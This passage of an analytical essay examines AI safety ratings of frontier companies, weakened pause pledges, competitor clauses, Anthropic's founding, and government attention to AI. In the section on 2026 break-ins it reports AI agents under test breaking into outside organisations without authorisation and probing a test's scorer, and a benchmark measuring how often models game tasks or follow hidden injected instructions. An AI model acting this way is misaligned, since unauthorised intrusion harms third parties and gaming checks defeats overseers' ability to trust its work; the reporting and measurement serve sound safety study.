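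These grades are low partly because of the experts' standards. In the winter 2025 edition, Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he said nuclear reactors must meet. By that standard, every company would fail today, and a company that cut its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent would still fail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share significant worries about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the issue. The experts' strictness probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes the companies' ranking.

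### Other ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores how well companies identify and limit risks. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and judged even Anthropic's risk management "weak". The institute's July 2025 index ranked the same five companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The two raters agreed on which company ranked higher in eight of the ten possible pairs, and both disagreements involved Meta.

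SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google does some good safety research but scored fairly low because its policies contain few firm commitments. Google's ranking therefore depends on whether a rater gives more credit for research or for commitments.

The two raters also disagreed about the direction of change. SaferAI scored Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower in 2025 than in October 2024, while the institute scored both higher in July 2025 than in December 2024. A funder of safety work at either company could have cited one rating as evidence of progress and the other as evidence of decline. The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators for its safety frameworks domain. It also draws on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website tracking companies' safety research, for its existential safety domain.

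An earlier rating from LCFI, a research centre at Cambridge, gave Microsoft 75 percent for its policies. Microsoft lost points mainly on responsible scaling, because its document only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. The gap between Microsoft's 75 percent and the 35 percent SaferAI gave its top company is mostly due to the ratings' different standards. The scores can rank companies within one rating, but they aren't comparable across ratings.

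### Policies, conduct or answers to a survey?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the index and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Over the same period, xAI stopped answering the institute's survey and Meta started. The index may reward companies for answering the survey, but these two cases don't establish that.

Answering the survey has little direct effect on a company's score. Survey engagement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If the experts weighted those ten indicators equally, moving from F to A on survey engagement would add 4.0/10/6, or about 0.07 points, while xAI's score fell by 0.52. Answering may help more indirectly, because the survey gives the experts evidence on whistleblowing and internal testing that they can't get elsewhere. But the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the winter 2025 edition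 for completing the survey, and their scores had risen since July by 0.03 and 0.32 respectively. Answering seems to matter less for a company that already publishes a lot.

xAI's conduct doesn't explain most of its fall either. The experts' most serious complaint was that its chatbot, Grok, had reportedly produced sexualised images of minors on a large scale. This belongs to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F in December. An F covers scores below 0.7, so even a drop to zero in that domain could explain at most 0.12 points of the overall loss. xAI's letter grades fell in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, which all depend heavily on what a company documents.

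The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation" because companies control what they disclose. Its staff can't check companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are true. They also can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

In the summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute noted that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. A low grade for DeepSeek may therefore mean that the company is careless, or that it answers to a regulator and sees no reason to publish voluntary promises. Mistral, a French company that came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises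 open models. Its argument is that users can add their own safety controls to these models, but users can also remove them.

### The pledges to pause

Someone worried about catastrophe would most like to know whether a company will stop development when continuing becomes dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features that companies' safety policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a model shows worrying capabilities before suitable protections are ready. The policies also share an intention to update periodically, which leaves companies room to rewrite that commitment.

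By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. It had committed to pausing on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need, and committed only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. In Epoch AI's capability ranking that July, Anthropic was slightly behind OpenAI, so the new policy would not have required a pause.

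Most grades for safety frameworks, the domain that covers these promises, stayed the same or improved, even though one of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

| Company | Safety frameworks, Dec 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

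Anthropic got a better grade for its framework after removing the framework's most important promise. The experts found the new policy the most detailed of the nine companies', with defined thresholds, a responsible officer and outside reviews, and they may reasonably have thought that this outweighed the loss of the promise. But someone who read only the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

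Arguably, the old pledge never had much effect. In the race model, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's new condition roughly matches what the model predicts a competitive company would do regardless of its promises. If the model is right, the rewrite made the policy more honest without making the company less careful. The opposing argument is that a company faces consequences for breaking a public promise, and removing the promise removes those consequences. Each company can also point to the others' retreat as a reason for its own.

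The pauses of August 2026 show that a company without a firm pledge may still stop some of its work after a security failure, but they don't show whether it would hold back a valuable model while a rival caught up.

### The break-ins of 2026

The security failures behind those pauses are the best available check on the grades, because the companies disclosed them after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models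 had breached three outside organisations without authorisation, during badly configured tests going back to April.

So the two companies with the highest grades had the best-known failures. There are three reasons not to conclude from this that the index is useless or even gives higher grades to less safe companies.

- A model has to be very good at hacking to break into a real company by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest models, and a weaker model from a careless company might have failed to get in.
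- These accidents happened during tests. A company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities more often has more chances for a test to go wrong, and the index gives credit for such tests.
- A company that reports its failures looks worse than one that hides them, and the index gives credit for reporting them too.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Company A runs 1,000 hacking tests, its agents escape in four of them (0.4 percent), and it reports all four. Company B runs 200 tests, its agents also escape in four (2 percent), and it reports only one. The public then knows of four incidents at A and one at B, although B's tests are five times as likely to end in an escape.

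But disclosure can't explain everything. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause. The public would have heard about that break-in even if OpenAI had kept it secret. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July fits the explanation better.

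The experts' written comments were a better warning of the events of July than their grades were. The experts thought companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally before release. They noted that OpenAI had completed its outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that it assess internal risks earlier. Even so, OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, 2.28.

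Running the same tests on every company's models removes the differences in testing and disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that does this with 17 benchmarks, launched by the start-up Gray Swan in late 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model games a task to get a good score without completing it. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 percent of the time. These results fit the index quite well, except that Google DeepMind ranks third in the index and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. But two other Google models were the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the text they were processing.

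OpenAI's excellent result for cheating is a little puzzling. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is close to what the benchmark is meant to detect. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the months between, or 25 short scenarios may not reveal what hundreds of agents will do over several days. The tracker also measures how a model behaves, not how much its maker cares about safety. A company that cares only about sales has good reason to train its agents not to cheat, because customers don't want work that only looks finished.

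### How to raise a grade without improving safety

Each edition of the index includes advice on how companies can raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". In 2025 the institute suggested publishing a whistleblowing policy, completing the survey and considering signing the EU's code of practice for AI. Most of these steps are worthwhile, but a company can take them without changing how it builds or releases models.

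Alibaba Cloud, for example, has no published safety framework and got a D− in that domain in 2026. If it published one as good as Meta's, which earned a C−, its domain score would rise by about a point and its overall score by a sixth of that, from 0.87 to 1.04. It would overtake Z.ai and move from D− to D without running any extra tests. According to the experts, Meta's framework doesn't give the board any power over decisions to release a model.

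A company can earn credit for a document that a scandal forced it to publish. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second, partly because it was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. The institute also noted that OpenAI had published the policy only after journalists revealed its highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company.

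Two of the ten information sharing indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute had recruited signatories for that statement. A company could be extremely careful about safety and still refuse to do either.

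Criticising companies for weakening their pledges may also teach them to promise less. The experts criticised four companies for this. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no safety framework, got an F in that domain, but the experts could not accuse them of weakening one. The experts' judgment limits this kind of gaming, since they can tell an empty document from a serious one. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", and one dismissed the general commitments that some companies had signed as "generic". They still gave xAI a D for its framework, a better grade than any of the four companies without one received.

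Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is already affecting internal discussions at companies, and that taking part "shows that they care". Taking part probably did show this when the index was new and companies had little reason to answer. As more journalists, customers and legislators read the grades, companies that don't care will have more reason to answer, so answering will be weaker evidence that a company cares.

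### Scoring a decision by a company's grade

The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential so that the experts can be candid, but this means outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. An easy improvement would be to publish the spread of grades in each domain, without names, which would show which differences between companies are larger than the differences between experts. Until then, readers can reasonably trust the broad tiers but not a change of a tenth of a point.

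The grades are hard to attribute to any particular decision. The index began more than seven years after the 2017 grant to OpenAI, so there is no grade from before the grant to compare with. Meta's grade rose in 2026 after a change of leadership, and companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. People who lobbied for those laws, trained Meta's safety staff or designed the index could each claim some credit.

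This measure's strength is that people mostly agree on which direction is better. Few think it is bad for a developer to care about safety, whereas many disagree about whether AI should come later. But a higher grade is good only if it reflects more concern, and it can do harm if it reassures regulators or customers about a company that has only improved its paperwork. One of the institute's experts warned of "safety-washing", where companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

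The grades use 37 indicators but omit how well a company protects its models from theft. They probably also undervalue safety culture, which the institute acknowledges is possible. An average across companies would hide the least careful ones. The nine scores in 2026 average 1.27, and that average would rise if the top three companies improved, even if the others did not. xAI, which scored 0.65 (an F), is also among the five companies with the most computing power. For the risk of a reckless release, its score may matter more than Anthropic's 2.66.

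## Does adding a more careful developer lower the risk?

In 2021 several researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Anthropic became another frontier developer, and it has had the highest grade in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Many people would consider it a success to have few leading developers, all of them careful. Anthropic's founding increased both the number of developers and their average level of care.

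### Joining the count and the grade

In a made-up example, three developers have safety grades of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, and a careful fourth joins with a grade of 3.0. The other three may stay as they were, copy the newcomer's precautions, or cut corners to keep ahead of it.

| Situation | Grades | Developers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| The others don't change | 3.0, 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 | 4 | 1.8 |
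| The others copy it | 3.0, 2.8, 1.6, 1.0 | 4 | 2.1 |
| The others cut corners | 3.0, 2.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 4 | 1.5 |

A single indicator has to weigh a higher average against a larger number of developers. One could subtract a fixed penalty from the average for each developer. If the other developers don't change, the newcomer raises the average by 0.4, so it improves the indicator only if the penalty is below 0.4. People who worry mainly about racing will choose a high penalty and people who worry mainly about careless companies will choose a low one, so they won't agree on whether the newcomer improves the indicator.

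The average is misleading even without the penalty. When all three original companies cut corners, the average still rises because the newcomer's grade pulls it up. Anthropic's grade has the same effect on the real average, which would be 1.10 instead of 1.27 in the 2026 index without it. Crediting Anthropic's founding with that 0.17 difference assumes that the company had no effect on anyone else's grade.

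A careful developer adds some risk of its own, so it lowers the total only if it makes other companies safer, takes business or staff from more careless ones, or produces safety research that outweighs the risk it adds.

### The founders' reasons

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company was founded, argues that safety researchers need to work on frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, demonstrating this will require large models. The company also wanted to be able to put new safety research into real products quickly.

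Anthropic's founders hoped to influence other companies by example. In September 2023 the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, hoping that competitors would write similar policies and that governments would later turn them into law. It calls this process a "race to the top".

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It gave some evidence of restraint. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude afterwards, when it was less of an advance over what the public could already use.

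That kind of restraint is hard to keep up. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the current period, subject to the limits in the company's safety policy. If safety research requires the best models, the company has to improve its own about as fast as the best models improve.

### The critics' reasons

Critics say that a company founded for safety can speed up the race. In 2023 one forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by 3 to 5 months. He thought OpenAI had almost no other rival at its level and would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic.

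The writer he was arguing with replied, much as Christiano had about ChatGPT, that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, because the companies already building such models had enough money to go at nearly full speed anyway. The commenter answered that early releases draw in money and talent that compound, so the effect was probably larger than the change in release dates.

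The commenter's figure looks too high. He attributes most of the 13 to 22 weeks to OpenAI releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4 somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have, but Christiano's critic estimated ChatGPT's whole effect at 8 to 16 weeks.

Anthropic has announced a funding round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Much of that money might otherwise have gone to other AI companies, but some of it probably adds to the race. Raising money also requires products. In a discussion of *Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader asked what releasing Claude to the public could achieve except a faster arms race. Another recalled that a limited release came about a month before Google invested $300 million and about two months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Anthropic's largest funder, went bankrupt.

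The 2023 commenter also predicted that a careful company would resist any rule that slowed it down substantially, because investors and talented staff don't want to hear that AI should slow down. This prediction has done less well, because Amodei called in September 2026 for a slower pace. But nobody has yet tested whether Anthropic would accept a law that required it to slow down.

### Did careful practices spread?

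By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework like Anthropic's, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which checks the frameworks for nine elements. Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven say they will try to bring out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

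The frameworks are more alike in outline than in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them, and the median was about 18 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already followed by any of its peers would score 54 percent, so most companies could have improved their scores substantially by copying others.

It is harder to tell how much Anthropic contributed to the spread. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The dates roughly fit, since OpenAI's framework came out in late 2023 and Google DeepMind's in 2024. But METR had introduced the idea and was already pitching it to companies in 2023, with help from Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member. Another company might have gone first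 if Anthropic had declined.

Later adopters had other reasons too. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that made the promise but have not published one. The law has since become another reason. In May 2026, OpenAI published an additional framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform those requirements. If so, its policy also contributed to the frameworks that companies wrote to comply with the law.

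Better evidence comes from safeguards that companies have built. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate models that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It says some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic's models would resist this kind of misuse less well without something very like the policy. He works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he isn't neutral, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

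Frameworks may have affected a larger decision at OpenAI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named two developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent. These were its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. That framework, which OpenAI wrote after Anthropic wrote its own, therefore gave the company a stated reason for caution, though the attack alone might have been enough.

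Anthropic admits that its example has achieved less than it hoped. It expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but slower studies haven't shown that it is high. This admission is more credible than the company's claims of success, because Anthropic has nothing to gain from making it.

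### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that the danger already exists, so one more model adds little to it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

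| Company | First framework | Clause about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Only for an "extreme emergency" in 2023; broader from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | February 2025; narrower from September 2025 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | Implied in the first framework |

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released such a model, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Anthropic's 2024 version required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

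Williams and colleagues give several reasons why total risk could rise anyway. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who get it, so a second careless model does more damage than one. A terrorist may not know about the riskier model, or may find the better-known one easier to use. Each careless model also adds another chance that a model escapes human control. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and may underestimate them when relaxing their own would be convenient. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

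These clauses apply only when a competitor's safeguards are weaker, so a careful newcomer doesn't trigger them. But they limit how much it can help. If its precautions depend on what the least careful company does, its grade overstates the protection the newcomer will provide when a reckless company catches up.

The dates also create a problem for Anthropic's supporters. If the fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic shows that good practices spread from it, then the fact that they added competitor clauses after Anthropic broadened its own suggests that the loophole spread from it too. Both the frameworks and the clauses could instead have come from a common source. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, already suggested that a company might continue its work if others were rushing ahead, provided it openly admitted that the work was no longer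 safe.

Karnofsky thinks careful developers should not slow down alone when others won't. He argues that meeting the toughest security standards implied by Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause of years, and that most people would have seen the pause as a false alarm because the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Either way, Karnofsky's position limits the example Anthropic can set. Other companies can copy its filters and published reports, but it is not offering to show them how to stop development.

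### The world without Anthropic

To settle the sign of the founding, one would have to know:

- whether the founders would have stayed at OpenAI, joined Google or left the field, and how careful they would have made their employer;
- when OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4;
- which company, if any, would have adopted the first safety framework, and how much later;
- how much of Anthropic's funding would have gone to more careless developers;
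- what safety research other people would have done on frontier models.

Much of what people cite is consistent with either answer.

| What happened | If Anthropic lowered the risk | If Anthropic raised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| It held back Claude in 2022 | A careful company gave up a head start | Its mere existence hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT |
| Competitors wrote safety frameworks | They followed its example | The frameworks reassured governments while the race went on |
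| Frameworks gained competitor clauses | Careless rivals made them necessary | A careful company that has to keep up becomes like the others |
| Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026 | The head of a leading company gets a hearing that outsiders don't | He had spent five years helping to set the pace |

People could still collect evidence that would fit one column better than the other. OpenAI's records from late 2022 would show whether its leaders were worried about Anthropic when they chose a release date for ChatGPT. The people who pitched safety frameworks in 2023 know which other companies were interested. If a second company was ready to sign, Anthropic brought the first framework forward by a few months at most.

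The sizes of these effects would still be unknown. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.2 percentage points of risk for each month of lost preparation, the commenter's 3 to 5 months would add 0.6 to 1.0 points. A two-week speed-up would add about 0.1. Anthropic's assessment of its policy gives no figure for the risk that other companies' frameworks and filters have removed, so neither increase can be compared with that reduction.

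The answer may also differ between 2021 and now. In mid-2022, the writer who argued with the commenter was more pessimistic about starting a careful company because he feared it would set off this kind of race. In 2023, after ChatGPT had set one off, he thought the extra harm was much smaller, though he remained ambivalent. If he is right, founding Anthropic could have been a mistake even if closing it today would also be a mistake. A researcher deciding whether to take a job there needs to know only what the company will change from now on, so an estimate of how much it sped up ChatGPT doesn't help.

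## Is more government attention a good sign?

AI companies can't rewrite laws the way several of them rewrote their own safety policies in 2025 and 2026. People who worry about advanced AI have therefore spent years trying to get officials to take it seriously, and funders count that attention as a success. Whether it is a success depends on whether governments respond by restraining AI companies or by deciding that their own country has to build powerful AI first.

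### Counting attention

The usual source for figures on government attention to AI is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2025* counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. The policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* focuses on laws, regulations, hearings and public money.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
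|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) |
| National AI laws passed in G20 countries | 0 (2016) | 11 (2025) |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 (2020) | 150 (2025) |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 (2016) | 58 (2025) |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 102 (2025) |
| US public spending on AI grants and contracts | $4.9 billion (2023) | $5.9 billion (2024) |

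All of these have risen, although the number of witnesses was higher still in 2023, at 131.

The figures depend on how laws are counted. For 2025, the chief economist of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, found 131 new state laws among 1,134 bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Stanford HAI found 150, counting only laws whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its count for the G20 includes one law from China and 25 from the United States. Chinese regulators have issued many binding rules on AI, including mandatory labels for AI-generated content, but the count covers only bills that became law. One broad law can also matter more than many narrow ones, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026).

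A larger problem is that the counts include both measures that restrict AI and measures that remove restrictions. Stanford HAI's examples of federal regulations from 2025 include the executive order that replaced President Biden's rules on safe AI and told agencies to drop whatever conflicted with the new policy, as well as an order to challenge state AI laws in court. The count of federal regulations on AI therefore stayed high in a year when federal policy moved towards deregulation. Witness counts are just as ambiguous. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, and national security and defence was the second most common subject.

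Government attention can lead to rules that constrain AI developers, support that speeds them up, or knowledge that officials may use for either purpose, so it is more useful to ask what the attention led to.

### Rules

The EU has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish information about their models since August 2025, and those whose models pose systemic risks have also had to assess and reduce those risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the EU market.

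In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027. These laws should make careless companies easier to spot, but they don't give anyone a general power to stop a release.

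Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The toughest bipartisan proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

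The White House has tried to remove state AI rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law, one of the broadest, before any court had ruled on the suits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements". A count of AI laws could still include the replacement as a new one.

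On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, outside auditors and a board committee to follow up on the findings. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is closer to the companies' own safety frameworks than to a law, and four of the six companies had already weakened their pledges to pause.

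The November elections may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. House members from both parties have since started an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest AI developers, so that it overrides only weaker state laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties of their own in several areas. The bill is not yet law, and the president could veto it.

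### Support

Governments have also used their attention to help developers, particularly in the United States:

- January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of advanced models to report to the government.
- July 2025: the White House published an action plan for AI, with executive orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing.
- November 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which tasks the Department of Energy with using AI to speed up science, and which Stanford HAI reports people compared in ambition to the Manhattan Project.
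- November 2026: Trump said he would penalise companies that build data centres outside the country.

Other governments promote AI too. Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to encourage research and use. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and China has 85.

Direct spending is probably the least important kind of government support. From 2013 to 2024 the US government put about $20 billion into AI, while private investors put in $286 billion in 2025 alone. A government can do more to speed up AI by granting land, power and permits, or by removing rules, none of which appears in an AI budget.

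### Knowledge

The international summits began as a way for governments to learn about the risks. Their names and results show how the purpose shifted.

| Summit | Date | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | The first AI safety institutes, in the UK and the US |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Pledges of more institutes, and safety promises from sixteen companies |
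| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | A declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which the US and the UK declined to sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | An agenda centred on economic and social benefits |

Both institutes also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Scoring attention by the word "safety" would show a decline, even though both kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the new names are better evidence of which arguments persuade ministers than of what officials know.

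In the United States, knowledge about frontier AI is moving closer to the security services. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme in which officials examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. A report on risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The director of national intelligence leads the force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

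When officials learn that a model is very good at breaking into computers, they learn that it is dangerous and that it would be useful to an intelligence agency. A government can use test results to write a sensible rule or to start a weapons programme, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is preparing.

### Can a warning start a race?

One argument is that government attention can make AI less safe. Someone warns a government that AI could soon give whoever controls it the power to overwhelm everyone else. Officials pay more attention to the power than to the danger, and decide to get there first. A rival government notices and does the same. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is and has reason to assume the worst. Both then cut back on safety to save time.

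International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one country's attempt to protect itself makes another feel threatened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the idea to the United States and China, and argues that American policy could provoke a race that China does not yet seem intent on. As part of its evidence, it cites a congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

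The commission's advice fits the argument well, but this doesn't show that AI safety advocates caused the advice. The commission's job is to study the threat from China, so it had its own reason to think in terms of a race. Companies also have a reason to promote that idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how officials and AI companies in both countries have used talk of an arms race to resist regulation, and dates the dominance of such talk to 2022. If companies gain from this talk regardless of what safety advocates do, the advocates are responsible for only part of it.

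Landau-Taylor predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would spend heavily on it for military purposes, so spending records are another check. In 2024 the US Defense Department accounted for about $600 million of AI contracts and about $110 million of AI grants, far less than the Manhattan Project, which cost tens of billions in today's dollars. But the figures stop at 2024, before most of the events above, and leave out classified work. They are evidence against the claim that early warnings had already set off a military spending race, but they are little help in predicting what happens next.

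### No attention, no rules

The opposing argument is that only a rule that binds all companies can hold, because companies have shown that they will drop a promise when competitors pull ahead. Legislators won't write such a rule about a danger they haven't heard of.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, warned of "irreversible harms" and proposed transparency and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that contains both. California seems unlikely to have passed it without several years of attention to AI safety, including the attention that produced the vetoed bill.

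Both arguments can be right. If binding rules require attention, a world without it has no rules, but a campaign that adds attention may still do more harm than good. Suppose that a binding rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a national race would raise it by 6. A campaign that makes the rule 10 percentage points more likely and the race 4 points more likely then raises the risk slightly:

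−(0.10 × 2) + (0.04 × 6) = +0.04 points.

These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides would have to estimate. If a race does three times as much harm as a rule does good, a campaign does more good than harm on average only if it is more than three times as likely to produce the rule as the race.

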